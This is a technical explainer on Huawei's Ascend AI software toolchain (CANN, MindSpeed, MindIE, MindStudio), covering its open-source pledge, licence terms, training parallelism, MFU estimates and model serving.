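# Huawei's Ascend software toolchain: MindIE, MindSpeed and MindStudio

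## The parts of the toolchain and what Huawei has made open

Ascend is Huawei's family of chips for training and running neural networks. Huawei, the Chinese electronics and telecommunications company, calls each chip a neural processing unit (NPU) and sells it as an alternative to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Such chips need software that turns a model written in Python into instructions for the hardware. Huawei's software for this is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. On top of CANN, Huawei supplies three sets of tools: MindSpeed for training large models, MindIE (Mind Inference Engine) for running trained ones, and MindStudio for finding out why a program is slow or gives wrong results.

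Moving a language model to Ascend may involve several parts of the toolchain at once, and a fault in one can show up in another, so it matters which parts outsiders can read and repair. In August 2025 Huawei promised to open nearly all of the code. It has since published much of what it named, but important parts of CANN are licensed for use only with Huawei's chips, and the compiler at the bottom of the stack was still closed in April 2026.

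### One matrix multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Most researchers write neural networks in PyTorch, a framework that runs a model as a series of operators, which are single computing steps such as a matrix multiplication. For each kind of chip, an operator needs a kernel, a compiled program that carries out the step on that hardware. The plugin torch_npu connects PyTorch to the kernels for Ascend. Its package page, Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026), includes a short test program that makes two random 2×2 matrices, moves them to the chip with `.npu()`, multiplies them with `x.mm(y)` and prints the result.

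When a program calls `x.mm(y)`, PyTorch's dispatcher checks which device holds the matrices and passes the work to the code registered for that device. torch_npu registers its code under PrivateUse1, a slot PyTorch reserves for hardware that its own source code does not cover, and maps the operator to a CANN kernel. The line therefore needs no change on Ascend, and only the label `npu:0` in the printed result shows that it ran on an Ascend chip.

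*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the layers underneath from outside Huawei. It reports on bringing two large models into service on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. In Yu's account, CANN has a runtime (ACL), an operator library, a graph compiler and a communication library (HCCL), the equivalent of Nvidia's NCCL. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices needs little of this. The runtime launches the matrix kernel on one of the chip's cores, where a memory-transfer engine brings in the numbers and a "cube" unit multiplies them. A vector unit in the same core handles element-by-element operations such as addition. HCCL is needed once a model is too large for one chip, because each chip then holds only part of a result and has to exchange it with the others.

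The layers have to be compatible versions. Version 2.14.0 of torch_npu works only with PyTorch 2.14.0, and Ascend's installation example pairs PyTorch 2.12.0 with torch_npu 2.12.0, CANN 9.1.0, and a driver and firmware that fit the hardware. Upgrading one layer can easily mean upgrading the others.

The test program runs in eager mode, where PyTorch launches each operator separately as Python reaches it. A language model runs many small operators for every word it produces, and the host processor can spend longer launching them than the chip spends computing. Graph mode avoids this by recording the sequence once and then launching it all with a single call. Nvidia's version is CUDA Graph and Huawei's is ACL Graph. Yu found the Ascend version more restrictive. If the operator library has no kernel for an operator or input shape, execution falls back to eager mode, because the inference path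 has no compiler that can generate the missing kernel on the spot, as PyTorch's TorchInductor does on GPUs.

Huawei does have a compiler of that kind. *HIVM* (Tarasov, Trachino et al., 2026), a talk by Huawei engineers to the LLVM compiler community, describes its stages. An Ascend backend for TorchInductor passes its output to Triton-Ascend, an Ascend version of the Triton language for writing kernels. The result goes to AscendNPU-IR, a compiler that optimizes the code for the chip, and then to BiSheng, which produces the final binary. Yu's complaint is therefore about what had reached one serving engine, a 0.13-series release of vLLM Ascend (the plugin that runs the open-source engine vLLM on NPUs), and does not show that Huawei lacks the technique.

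Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are especially demanding on all these layers. An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. This reduces arithmetic but adds communication, since the experts usually sit on different chips and tokens must be sent to them and back. The load on each expert also changes from batch to batch, which is hard to handle with a recorded graph. Yu counts MoE routing and the distribution of experts across chips among the paths that vLLM Ascend covers least. DeepSeek's large models are MoE models, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 brought many users to Ascend.

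### The Mind tools and their nearest Nvidia counterparts

MindSpeed corresponds to Megatron, Nvidia's open-source library for splitting the training of a model over many GPUs. Huawei built MindSpeed as an adaptation of Megatron, so it partly depends on code that Nvidia maintains. MindSpeed LLM, the toolkit for language models, also supports FSDP2, PyTorch's own method of spreading a model over chips, as an alternative to Megatron.

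MindIE makes trained models run faster and also runs the service around them, queuing incoming requests and sending them to the chips in batches. It is often compared to Nvidia's TensorRT, which does only the first of these jobs. To do both on Nvidia hardware, a user would combine TensorRT-LLM with a separate serving layer such as Dynamo. MindIE LLM runs language models, MindIE Motor manages the service, and MindIE SD generates images and video. MindIE Turbo is the component least like TensorRT, since it is a plugin that speeds up vLLM rather than an engine.

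MindStudio's Nvidia counterpart is Nsight, a family of profilers, which show where a program spends its time. MindStudio also includes msprobe, which checks numerical accuracy, and msModelSlim, which compresses models. Nvidia users get compression from a different product, and they have less need for accuracy checks because results from an Nvidia GPU are usually the reference for checking a port.

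### The pledge

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the opening of this software on 5 August 2025 at a summit in Beijing. He repeated the announcement on 18 September at Huawei Connect, the company's yearly conference in Shanghai. In that speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Xu said the pledge was Huawei's response to the many problems with Ascend that customers had raised after DeepSeek released its models.

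Huawei planned to earn its money from AI on hardware and to make the Mind series of "application enablement kits and toolchains" fully open source by 31 December 2025. That wording covers all three products, since Huawei's *Resource Download Center* lists MindSpeed and MindIE under application enablement and MindStudio under development toolchains.

For CANN the promise was narrower. Huawei would open the interfaces of the compiler and of the virtual instruction set, and publish the source of everything else. The compiler translates kernels into the chip's own instructions. A virtual instruction set is a stable layer just above those instructions, so that software need not change with each new chip; Nvidia's equivalent is PTX. With an open interface, outsiders can feed code into such a component but cannot see how it works or repair it. The deadline was again 31 December, for CANN as it stood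 on the 910B and 910C chips, and Xu promised to time the opening of later versions to the launch of the products. (A further point, the opening of Huawei's openPangu models, lies outside the toolchain.)

Much of the press coverage left out the exception and reported a full release, which Xu had never promised. Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025), published two days after the Beijing summit, announced a "full open-source release" of CANN. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026), a Chinese technology report from July, still describes CANN as fully open since 2025.

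On 20 September, Zhang Dixuan, who heads Huawei's Ascend business, added release dates. According to *Ascend* (2025), Huawei's summary of his speech, all CANN operators would be on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, by late September. The graph engine (GE), the Ascend C language for writing kernels, the domain-specific libraries and MindIE would follow in December. Zhang also committed 1,500 petaflops of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year to outside developers. This may matter as much as the source code to people without an Ascend machine, who otherwise have no chip on which to test their kernels.

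### What arrived

Huawei opened two parts of MindIE on 30 November 2025, a month before the deadline, according to the project pages *MindIE Turbo* (2025) and *MindIE SD* (2025). MindIE SD's repository includes the source of its Ascend kernels, and developers were still adding features in June 2026. The installation instructions in the Turbo repository begin with a step to "contact relevant personnel" for the package, evidently left over from when the code was private. Turbo's listed requirements include PyTorch 2.5.1, many releases behind the current torch_npu. Users can read Turbo's source, but Huawei may not be maintaining it. The openness of MindIE LLM matters less than it did, because Huawei has stopped adding features to it and recommends vLLM Ascend.

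MindSpeed LLM's code was already public before Xu spoke. In Ascend's repository, merge requests, which are proposals to change the code, had reached number 2,500 by about mid-2025 and passed 4,650 a year later. The licence file was last changed about a year before the latest of those requests. The pledge therefore seems to have left MindSpeed LLM's terms unchanged, and counting the software among the pledge's results would give Huawei too much credit.

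MindStudio is a collection of tools whose openness has to be checked individually. MindStudio's *public ip address* for the training tools, a list of the web addresses in their code, points to a public GitCode repository, mstt, which holds msprobe. The *public ip address* list for the inference tools points to another, msit, which holds a service profiler and msModelSlim. MindStudio's *LICENSE Statement* puts another tool, msKL, under the Mulan Permissive Software License, a Chinese licence with few conditions. These documents are good evidence that the command-line tools are open, but they don't cover the whole suite, and some components may still be available only as binaries.

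At least one component of CANN, the BiSheng compiler, was still closed in April 2026, when Tarasov and colleagues described it as "not yet open-sourced" and available only in binary form with CANN. This is consistent with Huawei's pledge, which covered only the compiler's interfaces, though the word "yet" suggests that Huawei's engineers expect more to be opened. Triton-Ascend and AscendNPU-IR, the layers directly above BiSheng, have public repositories, so an engineer who suspects a compiler bug can trace a kernel down to the code that enters BiSheng but has to ask Huawei about what happens after that.

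Huawei made the rest of CANN open source more or less as Zhang had announced. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported the work as finished in February 2026, after a Huawei media event. By July, the community had 67 projects and more than 12.44 million lines of code, according to 凤凰网科技.

| Part | Promise | What is public, and where | Licence and date |
|---|---|---|---|
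| MindIE Turbo | Open source in December 2025 | Source on GitCode | Apache 2.0; 30 November 2025 |
| MindIE SD | Open source in December 2025 | Source on GitCode, with kernels | 30 November 2025 |
| MindSpeed LLM | Open source by 31 December 2025 | Source on GitCode | Public before the pledge |
| MindStudio | Open source by 31 December 2025 | GitCode repositories for training tools (mstt) and inference tools (msit) | Mulan PSL v2 for msKL |
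| CANN apart from the compiler | Operators in September, the rest by 31 December 2025 | Source on GitCode | CANN Open Software License 2.0 for the graph engine and the ATB library; reported complete in February 2026 |
| BiSheng compiler | Open interfaces only | Binaries with CANN | Source closed in April 2026 |

### The terms of the CANN licence

The graph engine is covered by Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0*, which grants the right to use, change and pass on the software only for systems with Huawei AI processors. These include Ascend, Kirin and any other chip that Huawei designs, makes or supplies. A separate clause forbids using the code to develop software for anyone else's processors. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition most developers follow, does not accept licences that tie a program to one product or one field of use, so the graph engine is not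 open source by that standard. CANN's *Understanding Code of Conduct* places ATB, a library that accelerates models, under the same agreement.

This restriction hardly affects a team that only wants to run its model on Ascend. Its engineers may patch the graph engine and give the patched version to other Ascend users. The restriction does hinder rival chipmakers that want to reuse the code, which is presumably what Huawei intends, since it gives the software away to sell hardware. Other clauses affect ordinary users too. Huawei may revoke the grant if the user breaks any term, or sues anyone on the ground that the software infringes the user's intellectual property. The user then has to delete the software, and the agreement treats the rights as if they had never existed. A company with patents in this area will want a lawyer to review these clauses before it builds a product on a modified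 CANN.

Higher up the stack, the licence terms are mostly ordinary. torch_npu has a BSD licence and Turbo is under Apache 2.0, neither of which limits which hardware can be used. But there are exceptions, even among the Mind kits. The build folder of RAG SDK, for example, contains a copy of Huawei's Software License Agreement 2.0, which restricts disclosing performance data without Huawei's written consent. Its location suggests that it applies to the packaged program and not to the source, but anyone planning to publish measurements of a port should still check which licence came with each installer.

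### Who decides, and who writes the changes

Huawei founded a Technical Steering Committee for CANN at the September 2025 conference. A year later, according to 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026), the project also had a project management committee and special interest groups through which companies and universities take part. Neither that report nor Huawei's announcement of the steering committee names any members. Without their names, or at least their employers, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee's outside members could outvote Huawei's. torch_npu also has a technical committee, which reviews releases and settles major technical questions.

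财联社's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态*, a wire report from September 2026, quotes the Huawei manager Zhu Zhaosheng as saying that more than 5,200 people are active in the CANN community in an average month, that developers from outside Huawei outnumber those from inside, and that the project takes in over 30,000 new lines of code a day. At that pace the code would double in about fourteen months. The developer figures count a student who fixes one typing error the same as an engineer who rewrites the scheduler, so outside developers could be in the majority and still make only a small share of the changes.

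The visible commit histories give some reason for caution, because they fit a company that develops in public and accepts help rather than a foundation with several equal members. In MindSpeed LLM's log to mid-2026, almost all the authors have addresses at huawei.com or at h-partners.com, apparently a domain for Huawei's partner staff. One of the few exceptions changed the template for merge requests. Some entries mention tests in a "Blue Zone", which looks like an in-house test environment. A small sample from a copy of ops-nn, CANN's neural-network operator library, also shows a huawei.com author, and a bot does the merging. These samples are too small to give a percentage for CANN, and MindSpeed LLM is a separate project.

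Outsiders can contribute to CANN. Under its *Contributing Guide*, they sign a contributor agreement, then submit changes for review. CANN's *Quick Start* for the Ascend C repository offers a cloud development environment to anyone with a verified Huawei Cloud account. Huawei's commercial driver, firmware and CANN package are already installed there, so a contributor works on one open part on top of software that Huawei has packaged.

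### Code for the Ascend 950

The first test of Huawei's promise to publish new code along with new chips came in 2026. Xu had scheduled the Ascend 950PR, for recommendation systems and the first stage of answering a prompt, for the first quarter, and the 950DT, for training and generating text, for the fourth. In mid-April Tarasov and colleagues explained step by step how a kernel is compiled for the 950, and pointed to public repositories for Triton-Ascend and AscendNPU-IR. By June MindIE SD had attention operators for "A5" hardware, which should be the 950 generation by Huawei's numbering, since the 910C machines are A3. In July Huawei exhibited a working 950 system with 1,024 chips in Shanghai.

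Public work on the 950 was thus under way within weeks of the quarter Xu had planned for the 950PR, and before the date he gave for the 950DT. It is harder to establish whether CANN's own 950 code came out on the day the first chip went on sale, because the code's release date appears in neither the talk nor MindIE SD's history.

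## Training a model with MindSpeed

MindSpeed is an add-on to Megatron. The user downloads Nvidia's Megatron code from GitHub and installs MindSpeed beside it. MindSpeed then replaces the parts that would fail or run slowly on an NPU. Megatron still largely handles dividing a model among many chips. The feature list (*特性列表*) for MindSpeed Core, the base library, attributes data, tensor and pipeline parallelism to Megatron. Most of the features it attributes to Ascend save memory, handle long sequences or speed up single operators. MindSpeed LLM adds ready-made scripts for particular language models.

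### How MindSpeed changes Megatron

Python lets a program replace its own functions while it is running. MindSpeed keeps a list of Megatron functions, each identified by its full name and paired with a substitute. At start-up, it replaces each function with its substitute, then updates any loaded modules that still refer to the original. Some substitutes are wrappers that call Megatron's function and run extra code before or after it.

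For example, MindSpeed's optional MC2 feature replaces `ColumnParallelLinear` and `RowParallelLinear`, the Megatron classes that multiply matrices too large for one chip. If the user has not split the matrices across several chips, MC2 leaves Megatron unchanged.

This method saves Huawei from maintaining its own copy of Megatron, but it depends on names that Nvidia can change. If Nvidia moves a whole module, MindSpeed normally stops with an error. If Nvidia removes one function from a module that still exists, MindSpeed creates the missing name and attaches its substitute without raising an error at this stage. Megatron never calls that substitute, so the job may run without the Ascend version of that step. Some Megatron code also looks for GPU libraries as soon as Python imports it, so MindSpeed-Bridge, an add-on for Nvidia's Megatron-Bridge, activates the substitutes before those imports.

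Each release is thus tied to one version of Megatron. MindSpeed LLM's *Release Notes* (2026) pair version 26.0.0, from April 2026, with Megatron 0.12.1, PyTorch 2.7.1 and CANN 9.0.0. The Megatron and PyTorch versions had not changed since the September 2025 release. Version 26.0.0 also runs on four older versions of CANN. The base MindSpeed library can support a newer Megatron than MindSpeed LLM does. The *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide* for Twinkle, a training kit from outside Huawei, pairs Megatron 0.15.3 with a MindSpeed branch of the same number.

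Huawei maintains an ordinary MindSpeed LLM release for six months, according to MindSpeed LLM's *Introduction*, and does not promise to fix bugs in Megatron itself. A year-long project will need to upgrade at least once or have its own engineers backport fixes.

### Preparing the software, weights and data

Porting a model to Ascend starts with the version table. The team picks a MindSpeed LLM release, installs the matching driver, CANN, PyTorch and torch_npu, and then checks out the matching versions of MindSpeed and Megatron. A 2025 installation guide for MindSpeed LLM pinned MindSpeed to a single commit, so using the newest code of each project is a poor idea.

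The team also needs enough chips. For training all of a model's weights with MindSpeed LLM on sequences of 4,096 tokens, Huawei Cloud's *各模型支持的最小卡数和序列长度* recommends at least 8 single-die cards for Qwen3-8B, 16 for Qwen3-32B, 256 for Qwen3-235B and 512 for DeepSeek-V3.

Unless the team is training from scratch, it next converts the model's weights. Open models usually come in the format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Megatron uses a different one. A script in MindSpeed LLM converts weights in both directions and splits them into pieces for each NPU, so the team has to choose the parallel layout before running it. Another script turns the training text into token numbers. For fine-tuning, it accepts two common formats, Alpaca for instructions with answers and ShareGPT for conversations. Since version 26.0.0, MindSpeed LLM can convert both the weights and the data as part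 of the training job.

### Choosing the parallel layout

Training takes far more memory than the weights alone. Each parameter usually needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB before it processes any data, twice the memory of a 64 GB Ascend 910B2. There are four main ways to divide the load across devices, and large jobs combine them.

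The Pangu Team's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter MoE model on about 6,000 NPUs, using MindSpeed and Megatron with many changes of its own.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each large matrix among several NPUs, which must exchange results inside every layer. These exchanges need very fast links, so teams normally keep tensor parallelism within one server. The Pangu team split matrices eight ways. Splitting further saves more memory but leaves each chip with matrices too small to keep its cube unit busy.

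**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of NPUs, called a stage, a run of consecutive layers. Only the output of the last layer in each run has to be sent to the next stage, so slower links between servers suffice. Some NPUs sit idle, however, because later stages wait for the first results and earlier ones finish before the end. With 16 stages, the Pangu team calculated that this "bubble" would take 19% of the time. It cut the figure to 10.5% by giving each stage two smaller blocks of layers from different parts of the model.

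**Expert parallelism** applies only to MoE models and places different experts on different NPUs. A higher degree reduces the memory each NPU needs, but more tokens must cross the network. The Pangu team chose a degree of four and did not split individual experts with tensor parallelism, since they were already small.

**Data parallelism** makes copies of the whole arrangement. Each copy works on different text, so the batch size limits the number of copies. The copies combine their gradients after every step. Data parallelism is usually chosen last because it uses whatever NPUs are left. One Pangu copy occupied 8 × 16 = 128 NPUs, so the cluster had room for about 47 copies.

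For very long texts, MindSpeed can also divide a single sequence among NPUs. The Pangu team compared layouts in a simulator, which takes much less compute than trying them on the cluster. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2. That was close enough to rank layouts but too low for planning a budget.

### Launching the job and checking the loss

A launch script loads the CANN settings and starts one process per NPU. MindSpeed MM, Huawei's suite for models that handle images as well as text, starts these processes with `torchrun`, PyTorch's standard launcher. In MindSpeed LLM, the main program for training on Megatron is `pretrain_gpt.py`.

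A job that runs without errors can still be training badly, so the last step is to compare its loss (the model's prediction error) with that of a reference run, usually on GPUs. Both runs should start from the same weights and read the same data in the same order. The two loss curves will differ slightly because different chips add numbers in different orders, but a gap that keeps widening points to a fault. MindStudio's debugging guide advises comparing the two machines' hyperparameters, environment variables and library versions before looking for less obvious causes. A team without a reference machine, or a trustworthy log from one, has little to check its port against.

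### Megatron, FSDP2 or MindSpore

Under FSDP2, PyTorch's own method, each NPU stores a slice of every layer. Just before a layer runs, the NPUs collect its full weights from one another, then discard the full copy once the layer has run. This works on an ordinary PyTorch model, so developers don't have to rewrite a new architecture for Megatron first. However, it moves a lot of data, which becomes a problem on slow networks and with very large models.

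Huawei added FSDP2 to MindSpeed LLM in February 2026 as a "prototype", its label for features it has not fully validated. By April the supported models included Qwen3-235B. Ascend's *MindSpeed*, the documentation for version 26.1.0, links to FSDP2 guides for both porting a model and tuning its speed, so Huawei evidently expects new models to use FSDP2. Huawei is also still developing the Megatron side, where Ascend lists GLM5, Seed-OSS and support for the Ascend 950 among the additions in the same version.

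FSDP2 is easier to start with for a new architecture of moderate size. Megatron remains the safer choice for a very large MoE model, where control over each kind of parallelism matters most and where Huawei has published results. Either way, the team should check that its model is still on the list of supported models. Version 26.0.0 dropped Llama 3.1 and most sizes of Qwen2.5, among others, so anyone training those must use an older release or maintain the scripts themselves.

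The third option keeps Megatron but replaces PyTorch with MindSpore, Huawei's own AI framework. According to MindSpeed LLM's *MindSpore Backend*, users can switch without changing their code because MindSpore imitates PyTorch's functions. But this option runs only models written for Megatron, and it cannot combine fully sharded training with pipeline parallelism. It makes sense mainly for organizations that already use MindSpore.

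### Measuring speed with MFU

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

MFU = (tokens per second per chip × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second of the chip

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For an MoE model, the estimate counts only the parameters that a token uses. It leaves out the attention calculation, which grows with the length of the text.

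MindSpeed LLM's *Training Schemes and Features* gives a speed of 7,617 "Tokens/s" for Qwen3-8B on an Atlas 900 A3 machine with 16 dies. It does not state whether this is the speed of the whole machine, one die, or one card, which holds two dies on the A3. The unit must be established before calculating the MFU, because it changes the result by up to a factor of 16.

The peak speed of a die is also missing, but other figures allow an estimate. The cloud company CTyun trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 910B2 cards and reported 62 tokens per second per card at an MFU of 44%, which implies a peak of roughly 350 trillion operations per second per card. Huawei Cloud treats one die of its two-die cards as equal to one single-die card, so 350 trillion should be about right for an A3 die too.

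The table's speeds appear to be in tokens per second per card. At 7,617 tokens per second, Qwen3-8B needs 7,617 × 6 × 8 billion, or about 366 trillion, operations per second. If that were the speed of one die, the die would have to run at or slightly above its full peak, which no real training job does. If the speeds were totals for the cluster, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and is listed at 915 tokens per second on 512 dies, would have an implausible MFU of 0.1%. Huawei Cloud's formula for planning a training job also multiplies a per-card speed by the number of cards. On a per-card basis, the MFU for Qwen3-8B is 366 ÷ 700, or about 52%, and including attention would add a few points.

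On the same basis, DeepSeek-V3 reaches about 29%. Qwen3-30B, an MoE model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, reaches about 12% on 16 of the older single-die cards. Huawei's own MFU figures for older models, in a spring 2026 edition of MindSpeed LLM's *Introduction*, vary similarly, from 69.0% for Llama-2-7B on 8 NPUs to 44.1% for Llama-2-70B on 32 and 31.7% for the MoE model Mixtral-8x7B on 64. A good result with a small dense model is therefore a poor guide to how an MoE model will perform.

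### How much speed MindSpeed leaves unused

One way to find out whether MindSpeed could be faster is to write a program for a single model and chip, then compare their speeds. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to write such a program. Starting from an empty repository, the agents first had to reproduce the existing framework's calculations bit for bit. They could then reorganize the work for speed, as long as the model still learned equally well. The results for MiniCPM5-1B, a small dense model, were as follows.

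| Chips | Existing framework | MFU | MFU of the new engine | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Ascend 910 | MindSpeed | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| 32 Ascend 910 | MindSpeed | 33.6% | 37.0% | 10% |
| 2 Nvidia H100 | Megatron-LM | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |

The new engine for Ascend trained the model about as well as MindSpeed did. After 48,000 steps from the same checkpoint, the two losses differed by 0.0001. Average scores on eight benchmarks were 38.9 for MindSpeed and 38.2 for the new engine, though scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to five points in either direction.

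Many of the agents' changes removed overhead. They wrote the backward pass by hand, so PyTorch no longer had to work it out at every step, and they called their own matrix kernels directly instead of going through torch_npu. MindSpeed keeps such layers because it has to support many models. The 10 to 15% gain is a fair first estimate of how much this overhead slows training for a small dense model.

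These results are weaker evidence that MindSpeed wastes more than Megatron does on Nvidia's chips. The listed model dimensions are the same on both, but the H100 test used larger micro-batches and newer versions of PyTorch and Megatron. Only the Ascend engine used the Muon optimizer, where the agents found an easy saving by cutting about 2,500 kernel launches to 60, so some of the larger gain on Ascend may come from Muon. All three tests also used only data parallelism, so they don't measure the communication that dominates large jobs.

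The MindSpeed baseline may also be unreliable. He and colleagues state in the paper's main text that they counted operations identically for both engines, but they concede in an appendix that they had not verified how MindSpeed's log counts them. Attention makes up 15% of the operations in this model, so if MindSpeed's count left it out, that alone would create an apparent gain of about 18%, more than the entire measured difference. Comparing tokens per second would avoid the problem.

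### Pangu Ultra MoE at 6,000 NPUs

The Pangu team reached an MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 NPUs, up from 18.9% in an earlier set-up on about 4,000. Part of the improvement came from overlapping communication with calculation, and from recomputing or moving out data that would otherwise fill the chip's memory. The largest single gain came from changes on the host processor, which had been handing out work too slowly to keep the NPUs busy. He and colleagues' agents reduced the same kind of delay on two chips, so the host is a sensible place to look when a MindSpeed job is slow.

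The 30.0% MFU is hard to compare with the other figures here. The team reports 1.46 million tokens per second for the cluster, or about 240 per NPU, and the model uses 39 billion parameters per token. The simple formula above gives an MFU of only 16% for a peak of 350 trillion operations per second. The team must have counted more operations per token, assumed a lower peak, or both. Counting attention and the model's extra prediction layer would be legitimate, and some versions of the 910B are slower than the 910B2. But this nearly twofold difference is larger than any gain in the ForgeTrain tests, so an MFU reported without its operation count and peak speed is not enough to judge a port.

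## Serving a model with MindIE or vLLM Ascend

A trained model needs a serving engine, a program that keeps the weights on the chips, accepts prompts from many users at once and generates the answers. The main choices for Ascend are Huawei's own MindIE LLM and vLLM Ascend. Huawei now recommends vLLM Ascend and has stopped adding features or models to MindIE LLM. But MindIE LLM is faster in the published tests that compare the two, so a team may have to choose between speed on older models and support for newer ones.

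### The path of a request

Both engines handle a request in much the same way. Huawei's *Introduction to MindIE LLM* describes four layers that share the work: Server, LLM Manager, Text Generator and Modeling. Suppose a user sends a 2,000-token report and the model replies with a 300-token summary.

The request first reaches the Server layer, which accepts requests in the OpenAI, vLLM, TGI (Hugging Face's serving program) and Triton (Nvidia's inference server, not the kernel language) formats. An application written for one of these can usually keep its request code.

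Next, the LLM Manager's scheduler selects the requests the chips will work on. Each request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all 2,000 prompt tokens together and produces the first token of the summary. In decode, it produces the other 299 tokens one at a time, with a separate pass through the model for each.

A decode pass reads the model's weights from memory even if it produces only one token, so a chip that serves a single user spends most of its time moving data. If the scheduler batches many requests together, one read of the weights serves them all. A fixed batch loses part of this gain because short answers finish early and leave their places empty until the longest one ends. With continuous batching, the scheduler removes finished requests after each pass and adds waiting ones in their place. MindIE LLM's scheduler builds each batch from either prefill or decode work.

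*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an idea of the gain from continuous batching, though on an Nvidia H100. Qwen3-8B generated 24 tokens per second when Hugging Face's standard code handled one prompt at a time, 654 with fixed batches of 32, and 13,393 under vLLM. Continuous batching explains only part of the last increase, because vLLM also has faster kernels and better memory management.

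The LLM Manager's block manager looks after the KV cache. For each token, every attention layer computes a "key" and a "value", which the model needs again for all later tokens. The cache stores them, and for most models its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads that store a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. At two bytes per number, the key-value cache takes 147,456 bytes per token, or about 340 MB for the 2,300 tokens in the example. A 64 GB card that holds 16 GB of weights has room for at most about 140 such requests, and working memory reduces that further.

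Older engines reserved one contiguous stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might produce, and much of it stayed empty. A paged cache allocates small, fixed-size blocks as the answer grows, and one request's blocks can lie anywhere in memory. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to how an operating system manages virtual memory, and notes that paging almost eliminates fragmentation. More requests then fit into each batch.

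The executor, the last part of the LLM Manager, sends the batch to the Text Generator on every card that holds part of the model. The Text Generator turns the batch into input arrays and runs the model. A sampler then chooses each request's next token, either the one the model scored highest or a random one from among the likely tokens. If the answer is complete, MindIE LLM frees the request's cache blocks. Otherwise the request goes back to the scheduler for another pass.

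The Modeling layer contains the network itself. Huawei's engineers assemble each model from tuned modules for attention, MoE and other steps. These modules can split their weights across cards using tensor and expert parallelism, as in training. Each new architecture needs its own implementation in this layer, so it probably takes the most work to keep up to date.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

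Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share chips. A long prompt can occupy the chips for so long that other users' answers stall partway through. Operators therefore watch both the time to first token and the time per output token. In vLLM's *Next-Level Inference*, engineers from AMD and the company Embedded LLM ran the two phases on separate GPUs within one eight-GPU machine, which then handled 2.5 times as much work within its latency targets.

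On Ascend, MindIE Motor manages this split between prefill and decode. Huawei says a Coordinator sends each request to the prefill and decode instances with the lightest load, while a Controller assigns instances to either job and isolates or restarts those that fail. After prefill, the request's KV cache has to move over the network to the decode machine. Under vLLM Ascend, this transfer can use Mooncake, a system from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, according to UCM's *Distributed PD Disaggregation on Ascend*.

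A fixed split between prefill and decode machines can leave chips idle when traffic changes. Long prompts with short answers, for example, overload the prefill machines while the decode machines wait. *FlexNPU* (2026) describes a system that lets prefill and decode share NPUs and shifts capacity between the two phases. Its test on DeepSeek-R1 used 384 Ascend 910C cards and compared the system with a fixed split, which is common in large services. A small service with steady traffic has less reason to separate the phases.

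### How many chips DeepSeek-R1 needs

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take 671 GB, and a server with eight 64 GB cards has only 512 GB. The weights alone therefore need two servers. Two servers have 1,024 GB, which leaves about 353 GB for the KV cache, working memory and communication buffers.

MindIE's list of supported models is consistent with this. It gives 16 cards for the May 2025 version of R1 on A2 servers, which use the 910B, or 8 on the A3, whose cards have two 64 GB dies each. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a model of the same size, vLLM Ascend's *DeepSeek V3.1* also specifies at least two A2 servers.

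One byte per parameter assumes the team has compressed the weights to eight bits. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1's Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* started from a 16-bit copy and compressed it with MindStudio's msModelSlim. The 16-bit copy alone would take 1,342 GB, more than two servers can hold. Four-bit weights would take roughly 336 GB and fit on one server, but with a greater risk of losing accuracy.

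However, the number of cards a model needs does not depend only on its parameter count. MindIE LLM needs 32 A2 cards for DeepSeek-V3.2, twice as many as for R1, although the two models are about the same size.

### Huawei's switch to vLLM Ascend

Huawei's introduction to MindIE LLM now carries a notice that the engine is in maintenance mode and "will not support new features or models". Huawei recommends MindIE Motor with vLLM Ascend instead. The notice is undated, but the documentation for version 2.3.0 does not include it. MindIE 3.0.0 followed on 6 May 2026, and Motor's release notes for that version list the connection to vLLM as a new feature. Huawei's *MindIE*, the index to the 3.0.0 documentation, also puts vLLM ahead of MindIE LLM. Huawei therefore probably shifted its recommendation from MindIE LLM to vLLM Ascend in spring 2026 or shortly afterwards.

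Huawei gives no reason, but the most likely one is the work of adding every new model to two engines. vLLM has a large community outside Huawei, and support written for vLLM can sometimes carry over to Ascend unchanged. vLLM Ascend's notes for version 0.18.0, from April 2026, list experimental support for GLM5 and the Qwen3.x models "without any code modification". The newest models on MindIE LLM's list include DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.5.

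Huawei's *vLLM 0.4.2 版本昇腾框架适配说明* lists a wrapper for MindIE LLM among the adaptation's files, so in that version MindIE LLM ran the model underneath vLLM. The switch reverses this arrangement, and vLLM now runs the model underneath another part of MindIE.

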